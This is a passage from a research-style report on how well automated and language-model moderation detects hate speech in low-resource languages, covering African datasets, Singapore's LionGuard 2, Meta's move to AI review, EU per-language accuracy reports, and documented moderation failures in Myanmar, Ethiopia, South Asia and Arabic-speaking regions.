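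| Language | Encoder, own language | Encoder, all 15 languages | GPT-4o, 20 examples | Hate only: encoder (all 15) / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian Arabic | 57 | 69 | 74 | 56 / 71 |
| Amharic | 74 | 76 | 66 | 78 / 68 |
| Hausa | 82 | 78 | 59 | 73 / 41 |
| Igbo | 88 | 88 | 77 | 91 / 75 |
| isiXhosa | 79 | 82 | 58 | 72 / 38 |
| isiZulu | 81 | 84 | 71 | 80 / 68 |
| Kinyarwanda | 78 | 77 | 74 | 79 / 82 |
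| Moroccan Arabic | 78 | 79 | 76 | 69 / 61 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 65 | 64 | 64 | 49 / 57 |
| Oromo | 70 | 70 | 65 | 80 / 73 |
| Somali | 60 | 61 | 63 | 33 / 45 |
| Swahili | – | 90 | 83 | 88 / 80 |
| Tigrinya | 72 | 74 | 56 | 85 / 64 |
| Twi | 58 | 64 | 63 | 60 / 54 |
| Yorùbá | 57 | 59 | 71 | 12 / 53 |

The Swahili figure for training on one language is missing because the paper prints the Igbo scores in its place.

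Averaged over the fifteen languages, the encoder trained on all of them scored 74 and GPT-4o scored 68. The encoder led by 24 points in isiXhosa and by 18 or more in Hausa and Tigrinya. GPT-4o led in Algerian Arabic, Somali and Yorùbá, which all had few hateful tweets for training. Yorùbá had at most 50, because the researchers put at least 100 tweets with each label in every test set. isiZulu had no more than Yorùbá, but the encoder still scored 80 on hateful isiZulu tweets, perhaps because nearly all of them were about ethnicity.

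Training on all fifteen languages together helped most where data was scarce, raising F1 for Algerian hate speech from 27 to 56. The opposite happened to Persian and Malay when Bokaei and colleagues combined 14 languages. One likely reason is that the African datasets share labels and guidelines, while the datasets Bokaei and colleagues used came from separate projects with their own definitions of hate.

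Including a few examples in the prompt also raised scores a lot. GPT-4o's average over five prompts rose from about 62 with no examples to about 71 with 20. Google's Gemma 2 27B, the best of the open models, rose from 37 to 57 with five examples but only to 59 with 20. Some of this improvement has little to do with African languages. Without examples, the open model Mistral 7B scored 13, worse than guessing, probably because it failed to answer in the right form.

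It is less clear how much the African pretraining contributed, because Muhammad and colleagues didn't fine-tune an ordinary multilingual encoder such as XLM-R for comparison. Earlier research had found that encoders pretrained on African languages do better, but the hints in this study's results are mixed. AfriBERTa, whose pretraining included no Arabic script, scored 30 in Algerian Arabic, where another African encoder scored 61. But that second encoder came within two points of AfroXLMR-76L in Tigrinya and Twi, even though its pretraining included neither language.

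The paper gives F1 scores without the two error rates, so a platform can't tell from it how many harmless tweets these models would flag. The researchers say that nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should check the results.

### A small classifier for Singapore

Singaporeans often write in Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese, Malay and other languages. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government technology agency built for this kind of text. Government services use it to screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies.

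LionGuard 2 sends each text to an OpenAI embedding model, which returns 3,072 numbers. A small network with 850,000 parameters turns these into a safe-or-unsafe score and separate scores for six kinds of harm: hate, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and misconduct. Some kinds have two levels of severity. For hate, the network estimates the chance that a text is at least discriminatory and the chance that it is outright hate speech, and its design keeps the second estimate from exceeding the first. The network trains in about a minute on an ordinary processor.

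The training set has 26,207 texts. About 20,300 are comments from Singaporean forums, 2,100 are comments that a language model rewrote as chatbot requests, and 3,800 come from public English datasets. The team compared six language models with six human annotators, used the three that agreed best with the humans to label the texts, and kept only the texts on which all three gave the same label. Labelling with models is cheap, but requiring all three to agree probably also removed many of the borderline cases that moderators find hardest.

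On RabakBench, a test in Singapore's languages, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88 in Singlish. Amazon's service was next with 70, and Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 61. LionGuard 2 also led in Malay and Chinese, scoring 78 in one and 88 in the other (the paper's tables are inconsistent about which is which). In a separate set of 391 cases by native speakers, its lead over the next best system was smaller, at 8.3 points in Malay and 2.4 in Chinese.

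Training on local data mattered far more than model size. In a pilot, the team fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on Singlish, which raised its score on the Singlish part of RabakBench from 55 to 90. An early version of the small classifier scored 86. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a specialised chip.

The source of the training data mattered too. The classifier averaged 80 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45 when trained only on public English data, and 82 when trained on both. A version trained on Singlish scored 51 on the Tamil part of RabakBench, but adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to its training data cut that to 23. The team suspects that the translations left out the abuse or misrepresented it.

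LionGuard 2's main weakness is Tamil, where it scored 67, behind Google's service and Llama Guard 4 (both 73). It also depends heavily on OpenAI's embedding model. With embeddings from the next best supplier, its Singlish score fell from 88 to 64, and if OpenAI changes or withdraws its model, the team has to retrain and retest everything. In about 4% of cases, the overall score and the scores for specific harms contradict each other.

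The comparison with other systems also somewhat favors LionGuard 2. Some of the people who built it also created RabakBench, and it learned the categories that RabakBench uses, while the other systems learned different ones. It had no such advantage on general English tests, and it beat Llama Guard 3 on some of them and lost on others. The paper doesn't test a large general model that receives the categories in its prompt.

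### Adapted and general models on the same posts

Bokaei and colleagues compared zero-shot GPT-4o with a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B in 14 languages. GPT-4o had an average macro-F1 of 65, and LLaMA-3-8B had 85. The gap was largest in Urdu, where GPT-4o scored 45 and LLaMA-3-8B scored 85 on a dataset of posts written in Latin letters. Fine-tuning also raised the average score of Gemma 4, a small Google model, from 65 to 88.

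Some of this gain comes from learning the dataset rather than the language. Gemma 4 also improved from 87 to 97 in English, which it already handled well. Each dataset has its own keywords and its own definition of hate, and a fine-tuned model learns these too. That helps on test posts from the same dataset but may not help on a platform. Some of the gain does carry over to other datasets. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model that was trained on several hate speech datasets generally beat its own zero-shot scores on a dataset left out of its training.

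F1 also doesn't show whether a model missed less abuse or flagged fewer harmless posts. The *ALTO* study reports both. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on about 2,100 posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, and compared them with OpenAI's open guard model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which they did not fine-tune. The table shows the share of abuse missed, then the share of harmless posts flagged, which is calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

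| Language | GPT-OSS-Safeguard (120B) | Encoder, one language | Encoder, all three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 38% / 6% | 21% / 12% | 16% / 30% |
| African French | 32% / 32% | 21% / 28% | 13% / 50% |
| Swahili | 61% / 8% | 22% / 32% | 18% / 37% |

Adaptation reduced both misses and wrongful flags only in French, and only with the encoder trained on French alone. In Swahili, it cut misses by almost two-thirds but quadrupled wrongful flags. Most of the additional wrongful flags were on harmless posts about women or gender. The Swahili encoder flagged 66% of these posts, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 19%. In one wrongly flagged French post, the writer used *go facile*, African French slang for a promiscuous girl, to describe herself without malice.

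A lower threshold would also reduce misses while increasing wrongful flags, so it helps to average the share of abuse caught and the share of harmless posts left alone. On that average, the single-language encoders beat GPT-OSS-Safeguard by six to eight points in every language, a real but modest improvement. The encoder trained on all three languages was no better than GPT-OSS-Safeguard in Arabic or French, where it mostly made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

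The evidence for general models has become stronger in 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra, with only eight labelled examples, matched the fine-tuned encoders on sexist comments in Arabic dialects. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that open general models with a suitable prompt beat fine-tuned BERT encoders at detecting offensive Danish, but the encoders performed poorly, with best scores of only 0.39 and 0.35. According to the paper, fine-tuning the general models would probably improve their results further.

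Evidence from languages with very little text is similar, though it isn't about moderation. *Ibom NLP* (2025) tested models on sorting texts by topic in four minority languages of Nigeria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given no examples, was competitive with encoders fine-tuned on more than 700. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse, averaging 49 in the four languages compared with 89 in English.

Newer models don't do best on every test. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a family of guard models, reports that GPT-5.1 caught only 45% of the harmful requests in one multilingual test of chatbot prompts. On chatbot answers, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.82 and the largest SingGuard model 0.90. Small general models can do very poorly. On hate speech in Roman Urdu, LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.21 zero-shot in *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), and Mistral 7B scored 0.56.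 *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) raised Mistral's score to 0.67 by putting examples in the prompt. But examples don't reliably help. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, every prompt with examples did worse than the prompt without them.

The kind of error each model makes also varies between studies. In the Arabic dialects, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged more harmless comments and the encoders missed more sexist ones, while in *ALTO* most of the over-flagging came from the encoders. The training data may explain this, because 42% of the posts in *ALTO* were abusive, which would make an encoder trained on them more likely to flag a post. A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold so that both flag the same share of harmless posts, say 2%, and then count the harmful posts each one misses, but none of these papers reports this.

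On this evidence, fine-tuning is still the safer choice for a language with a few thousand well-labelled examples. Where there are only a few dozen hateful examples, as in Yorùbá, a strong general model with examples in the prompt may well be better. A platform can also combine the two by fine-tuning a general model, as Bokaei and colleagues did.

### What adaptation costs

Labelling is the most obvious difficulty. A platform needs native speakers who know the rules and the local slang. Muhammad and colleagues found that the usual crowdwork sites can't supply them for many African languages, so they had to recruit and train annotators themselves, with a native speaker checking the work in each language. In *ALTO*, two women from the region labelled the posts in each language, and a third with more experience settled disagreements. Even so, agreement on whether a post was about gender was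 only 0.40 in Arabic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Labelling abusive posts can also harm annotators. Those working on *ALTO* were trained to recognise trauma and limit their exposure before they started, and those working on *AfriHate* could quit at any time. If the last 1,800 of 2,000 posts improve a model by only six points, annotators have read a lot of abuse for a small gain. Language models can do part of the labelling, as they did for LionGuard 2, but in other studies they have passed on their own bias against dialects.

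Labels also go out of date. Kenyans who stirred up hatred with one Swahili word in 2007 had switched to another by 2022, and some of the tweets in *AfriHate* are from 2012. A platform therefore has to keep collecting new posts in every language it supports, including small languages for which it may have no staff. LionGuard 2 can be retrained in minutes, but only after someone has found and labelled the new slang.

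Training a model for one purpose can make it worse at another. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found that general models were worse language tutors after further training on African languages. The paper suggests that the extra training text, which included code and mathematics, didn't suit the task. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* warns that fine-tuning across languages can also break a chatbot's safety training. A classifier that only moderates has fewer abilities to lose, but the Arabic and Hindi models of Röttger and colleagues still became worse at recognising a kind of hate that their training posts didn't cover.

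Outsiders also depend on the platforms for data. Muhammad and colleagues could collect up to ten million tweets a month through Twitter's free access for academics, which has since ended. For *ALTO*, the researchers typed keywords into X's search bar and scrolled while a script saved the results. They also ran tiplines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger where people could report abuse, but uptake varied widely by region. Platforms already hold the posts, the user reports and the results of appeals, so they could build these datasets far more cheaply than anyone else.

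## What do platforms deploy, and what do their figures show?

Meta is handing much of its content review to large language models and reports that they make fewer mistakes than people. Its figures are averages over all languages, so they don't show how well the models work in any one language. European law requires the largest platforms to report accuracy for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but the first standardised reports are incomplete and hard to compare.

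### Meta's move to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for moderation over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply its reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems are built on large language models. Meta's stated priorities are scams, illegal content and other severe violations. It promised to switch to the new systems only where they consistently did better than its existing methods, and to leave the riskiest decisions to people.

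*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 25 June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, reported that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review. Those requests include cases that older classifiers were too unsure to decide alone, so the models are probably now deciding many of the harder cases. For some types of content, Meta wants AI to handle nine in ten cases by the end of 2026. The Financial Times's sources say the main aim is to save billions of dollars, which Meta denies.

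According to heise's summary, Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so the models have few such decisions to learn from in languages with few reviewers. Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to the same summary. Good results with Gemini in Urdu, for example, would not show that Muse Spark works in Urdu, so Meta would have to repeat its tests in every language.

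### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

In November, Meta told the Guardian that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the full statement. If the tests are sound, both wrongful removals and missed harm have fallen overall. But Meta did not break down either figure by language, and the early successes it described in March concerned scams, hacked accounts, impersonated celebrities and sexual solicitation, not hate speech.

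Meta employees gave the Guardian a very different account. They said the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and often remove posts that broke no rule. They also said users now find it harder to get such mistakes corrected. Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026) reproduces the article's opening, which says some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. That count may have risen partly because more people knew to contact the group. The employees gave no error rates, and people whose teams are shrinking have reasons to be critical.

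Meta's average and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, while the AI gets 8% wrong in the big languages, which account for 95% of decisions, and 22% wrong in the rest. Its overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers' rate, but it makes more than twice as many mistakes as they do in the smaller languages.

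Meta's regular reports have the same limitation. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, here the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Social Media Today quoted more than 90% and more than 87% for the third quarter of 2025, so Instagram in particular seems to have improved. But if one in every thousand removals on Facebook were in Igbo, and all of those were wrong, the global figure would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

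Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a more flattering figure: Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of items. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from about 0.10% to 0.07–0.08%. This is evidence that the models can reduce missed violations, but recognising nudity takes little knowledge of any language.

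Meta tests a new system by comparing its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It had no reviewers working at scale in Igbo, so "fewer mistakes than humans" means little for that language.

### Covering a language

Meta claims to cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a count of languages, and the two are easy to confuse. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the response to the plan by the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), mistakenly describes the claim as covering 98% of the languages that people online speak, which would be a far larger achievement. A few hundred languages could be enough to reach 98% of people, because most languages have few speakers.

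The share of people is also ambiguous. Many Igbo speakers also speak English, and Meta doesn't explain whether it would count them as covered if its systems worked only in English.

A model may cover a listed language only in the sense that it accepts a post in that language and returns a label. PolyGuard, for example, covers Arabic but did little better than guessing on the Egyptian test cases.

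Meta also reports that its systems understand regional slang and code words. Its published example of such nuance is a fake sporting goods shop, which the AI recognised from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address, none of which requires an understanding of slang.

### The European duty to report by language

Article 42(2)(c) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, broken down by each official language of the member states. Since July 2025 they have had to use common templates that include accuracy, precision and recall. The first reports in this format covered the second half of 2025 and came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission.

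In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports of eight large platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown, probably because its content is mostly visual.

The study's main analysis says LinkedIn reported figures for 22 languages, but a later passage says it reported by country. The first is more likely to be correct, because elsewhere the study counts only three platforms that reported by country. LinkedIn is available in only 15 of the official languages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published LinkedIn's hate speech moderation report* (2026).

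Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures. Most people in Ireland post in English, so we can learn almost nothing about Irish from a figure for Ireland, and a figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German. Snapchat explains that it generally doesn't track what language a post is in. If so, it can't know whether its moderation works worse in some languages than in others.

The table shows the overall figures that each platform reported. The last column gives the share of violating posts implied by the other three figures, and is not in the reports.

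| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages (probably) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3% to 10% |
| X | 7 languages | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| Pinterest | None | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 75% |
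| TikTok | By country | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| YouTube (users' content) | By country | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| Snapchat | By country | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Over 100% |

### Why accuracy can be 1.00 when recall is 0.52

Facebook reports an accuracy of 1.00, although by its own measure its systems missed nearly half of the violating posts. This is possible because very few posts violate the rules. If 300 of 100,000 posts are violating, a system that flags nothing is 99.7% accurate. A system with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 156 of the 300 and wrongly flag six or seven other posts, so its accuracy would be 99.85%, which rounds to 1.00.

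Accuracy is therefore almost useless for comparing languages. If the same system caught only 30 of 300 harmful posts in Maltese, with the same precision, its accuracy would be 99.73%, which also rounds to 1.00.

Recall is the figure to look at, but the platforms can't all have measured it in the same way. If a platform calculated all three figures on one set of posts, they reveal how common violations were in that set:

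share violating = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

Violations made up 96% of TikTok's test set and 75% of X's, far more than in an ordinary feed. The two companies may have tested their systems mainly on posts that software or users had already flagged, and recall on such a set leaves out abuse that nobody noticed. Facebook's set contained about 1% violations at most, which is much closer to an ordinary feed, so its recall of 0.52 could come from a more realistic test than TikTok's 0.938. X's recall of nearly 0.99 is also hard to reconcile with the independent audit of Twitter, which found about 80% of hateful tweets still online after five months, though the audit covered only hate and only 2022.

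Snapchat's three figures imply that more than 100% of posts broke its rules, so they can't all describe the same posts. Snapchat may have averaged them over countries or types of violation. YouTube's recall of 0.0015 would mean that its systems caught three of every 2,000 violations, but it reported 0.9996 for advertisements. The most likely explanation is that YouTube used different definitions for the two figures.

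The platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, and these records conflict with their reports on how much moderation is automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation but also recorded making them on the day of the post, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated.

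### Wrongful removals by language on Facebook

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, before the common reporting templates applied. Meta measures accuracy by the share of automatically removed posts that it later restored. The report also gives the number of reviewers for each official language. These reviewers work on both Facebook and Instagram.

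| Language | Automated removals later restored | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 |
| German | 18.5% | 635 |
| French | 15.7% | 606 |
| English | 10.7% | 310 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 3 |
| Polish | 9.7% | 135 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 0 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 |

The lower rates for Irish and Estonian than for Italian could mean that Meta made fewer errors or that it corrected fewer of them. Meta restores a post only if somebody notices the mistake, usually because the user appealed, and it had no reviewers for Irish and three for Estonian. Meta cautions that some restored posts did break the rules and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

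Most of these removals also require little understanding of language. Spam made up 56% of the posts that software removed in the EU, nudity another 14%, and hateful conduct 2.3%. The systems could therefore misjudge hate speech badly in one language without changing that language's rate much.

Meta's overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%, lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages on Facebook. The overall rate presumably includes disabled accounts as well as posts. In the EU, software disabled 105 million Facebook accounts in those six months and removed 19 million posts. The overall rate badly understates how often Meta restores posts that software removed.

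### Who reads which language?

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to disclose how many people moderate in each official language. About two-thirds of Meta's reviewers in 2025 worked in Spanish or Portuguese, but they also handle posts from outside the EU.

Among languages spoken mainly in Europe, the number of speakers doesn't fully explain how many reviewers Meta had for each language. It had about 17 German-language reviewers per million Facebook users in Germany and Austria, and 24 Croatian-language reviewers per million in Croatia. For Polish it had between five and six per million in Poland, and for Latvian fewer than three per million in Latvia. These ratios are rough because they leave out Instagram users and people who live in one country and post in another's language.

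Very small teams also can't cover every hour of the day. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, so Meta couldn't have had an Estonian or Latvian reviewer available around the clock. Meta says its review team works day and night in more than 80 languages, which must be true of the team as a whole and not of each language.

Meta had about 4,600 more reviewers worldwide for content that it considers independent of language, such as nudity. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators of this kind in the second half of 2025 but didn't explain what they do. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. Meta counted all of its reviewers as proficient in English, though only 4% worked exclusively in it. Counts of proficient moderators don't show how much time they spend on posts in each language.

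The number of human reviewers is falling as language models take over their work. Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell by almost a quarter, from about 7,700 in its March 2026 report to about 5,900 in the next one, according to Social Media Today. A cut of that size would still leave several hundred reviewers for German, but a language with only three reviewers can hardly lose any.

Even full compliance with Article 42(2)(c) would leave out most of the world's languages. The duty helps speakers of Maltese and Irish, which have little text for training models. It doesn't cover Basque, Turkish or Arabic, even when people in the EU post in them. Meta has reviewers for some other languages that people in the EU use, but its report doesn't give their numbers. Its reviewers worked in more than 80 languages, at least 56 of which are outside the duty. The duty also doesn't cover Igbo, Hindi and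 most of the other languages in which tests or individual cases have revealed serious failures.

### The Oversight Board's view

The Oversight Board has been cautiously positive about Meta's plan. Aswad and colleagues expect that language models could reduce wrongful removals, catch violations on a scale human reviewers can't match, and spare those reviewers some of the worst material. They also think the models might improve moderation in low-resource languages, which is plausible given how little Meta's earlier systems offered speakers of languages like Igbo.

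They are concerned that models still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, that they can be biased or produce false information, and that safeguards may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. Abuse in underrepresented languages often depends on coded language, so the expected gains there are far from certain. The co-chairs asked Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Results by country would not be enough, because a single conflict can involve several languages.

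On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board opened a research project on the use of large language models in content moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks the public for evidence on how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how they perform in low-resource languages, and how outsiders could test and audit them. It also asks for advice on when a system should pass a post to a person. The Board intends the resulting report to guide all companies that use such models, not only Meta.

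The Board has early access to Meta's new system, which could give it evidence that outside researchers lack. But that access is confidential, so the public may not see error rates for individual languages unless Meta agrees to release them.

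## Who is harmed by unequal error rates?

People are harmed when a platform leaves up incitement against them or deletes lawful posts about politics or war. Investigators have documented both kinds of harm in underrepresented languages but have rarely been able to trace a case to a language model's mistake. Understaffing, badly written rules, ranking algorithms and governments also played a part in most known cases. Researchers therefore have to infer from error rates how many people models' mistakes have harmed in each language.

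### Myanmar

In 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country while hatred against them spread on Facebook. A UN fact-finding mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective", according to *U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'* (Jamieson and Whittaker, 2018). The mission's chairman said social media had played a "determining role", as quoted in Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). He added that in Myanmar, social media meant Facebook.

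*Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a 2018 Reuters investigation, found that Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 and added a second in early 2015. English-speaking contractors in Manila also reviewed posts from Myanmar, and one recalled telling Facebook that they didn't know the language. The UN mission reported a post that called a human rights worker a traitor for supposedly helping the mission, and that had drawn comments calling for the worker's death. Facebook rebuffed the mission five times, according to The Intercept (2018).

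The software also had trouble with Burmese because of how phones encoded the text. Most of the world uses Unicode, which gives each character a standard code, but over 90% of phones in Myanmar used a different system called Zawgyi, according to Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018). Zawgyi uses some of the same codes for different characters, so a model trained on one system can misread the other. Writing for Facebook, Warofka acknowledged in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) that this made harmful posts harder to detect automatically.

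Facebook's translation tool translated a call to kill every "kalar", a slur used against Muslims, as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation doesn't prove that a classifier missed the post.

By November 2018, Facebook had hired 99 native speakers to review posts, or about five per million users in Myanmar, roughly the ratio it had for Polish in 2025. Warofka also reported that Facebook's own systems had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13% in late 2017. This figure leaves out hate speech that nobody found, so it doesn't measure recall. The extra enforcement may have led to more wrongful removals. A local monitor quoted in Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* saw an increase in moderation errors in the same quarter.

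Better language coverage would have addressed only part of the problem. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examined the army's role in spreading hate through 43 Facebook pages in the second half of 2017. Facebook's rules were also too narrow, since it did not begin removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence until 2018. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned, drew on consultations with about 60 people and also pointed to weak laws and long-standing discrimination. According to Warofka, BSR concluded that Facebook had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

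The violence and Facebook's neglect of Burmese are well documented, but these investigations didn't measure how much violence better moderation would have prevented. The crisis shows what can happen when a platform has hardly any capacity in a language. Because it predates XLM-R and later pretrained multilingual models, it doesn't show how much harmful content such a model would have caught.

More recent evidence comes from Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group found 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law, more than half of which targeted Rohingya. It watched each post for a month, during which over half disappeared. It then reported the rest and appealed against rejections where it could, but this led to few removals, and more than a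 third of the 232 posts stayed up.

This is a clear improvement on 2017, though Facebook's true miss rate can't be estimated from the sample. The group found posts partly through keyword searches and couldn't tell whether Facebook or the author had deleted a post. It also reported particularly dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the data. Some of the misses may be due more to policy than to technology, because Meta had cut back its proactive moderation in 2025.

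### Ethiopia and South Asia

Amnesty International similarly found in 2023 that Meta had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans during the 2020–2022 war in northern Ethiopia by failing to moderate hateful posts and by using ranking algorithms that spread them. Meta could review posts in four of the more than 80 languages spoken in Ethiopia.

In November 2021, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, after Facebook posts identified him and made accusations against him. His son, Abrham Meareg, had reported posts to Facebook, but heard only after the killing that it had removed one. He and others sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022, asking the High Court to order changes to the ranking algorithm, more reviewers and a fund for victims. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction, but the High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case. The ruling didn't decide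 whether Meta was liable.

The case is as much about ranking as about posts that moderation missed. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most reactions can spread hostility through posts that break no rule, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't prevent that.

In Sri Lanka, anti-Muslim posts spread on Facebook before and during riots in 2018 that reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. APC, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, the country's largest language. It cites a consultancy that Facebook had hired to investigate. As in Myanmar, the evidence documents the staffing failure but not how much it contributed to the violence.

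Language explains less of the moderation failure in India. In 2024, Meta approved 14 of 22 test advertisements that insulted Muslims or called for their elimination, according to APC. The advertisements were in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English, at least one of which is among the best-resourced languages in the world. APC also cites a 2020 Wall Street Journal investigation that found the company reluctant to enforce its hate speech rules against several politicians from India's ruling party, a problem that improving a model's Hindi would not fix.

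Research on deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) compares languages more directly. A study of Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh by Gamage and colleagues, in a special issue of the Journal of Online Trust and Safety (2026), found that deepfakes in South Asian languages stayed online after people reported them, while platforms removed English equivalents. The failure therefore lay at least partly in how platforms handled reports, not only in automated detection.

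### Wrongful removal in Arabic, Urdu and Somaliland

In a 2022 review commissioned by Meta, BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content during the May 2021 violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Arabic speakers therefore lost more lawful posts, while people attacked in Hebrew posts got less protection. BSR considered the bias unintentional.

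A model caused only part of this. Meta also sent Arabic posts to reviewers without checking whether they knew the dialect. Its rules on dangerous organisations affected Palestinians more than Israelis, because its list of banned groups follows American terrorism designations, which include Hamas.

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen. According to these documents, Facebook's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the systems deleted were non-violent, a precision of 23%, since Facebook can hardly have deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts.

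Precision that low would be a very poor basis for deleting posts automatically, and many people lost posts they had a right to publish. But it doesn't show that the systems were worse in Arabic than in English, because it may partly reflect how rare terrorist content is.

Sometimes the moderation rule itself causes the harm. "Shaheed" is often translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents or as victims of violence. Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on its list of dangerous individuals. A model that applied this rule perfectly would still have removed news reports and neutral discussion. The Oversight Board published an opinion on the policy's effect on freedom of expression.

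Meta removed an Indian newspaper's Urdu post reporting that the Taliban planned to reopen schools for women and girls, despite Meta's exception for news. It also restricted some of the poster's account features. The rules were unclear about what counted as praise, and Meta had too few Urdu reviewers to correct the mistake, so this is mainly a documented failure of policy and staffing.

The Oversight Board also found, in a decision covering four cases, that Meta's systems failed to safeguard independent journalism in Somaliland. The finding concerns Meta's systems in general, so the failure can't be attributed to a language model alone.

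Removing posts can also destroy evidence of crimes, even when the posts break the rules. In its Myanmar assessment, BSR suggested that Facebook explore ways to preserve removed content for use as evidence, and Facebook has since given UN investigators data that it preserved in 2018.

### What users in four languages report

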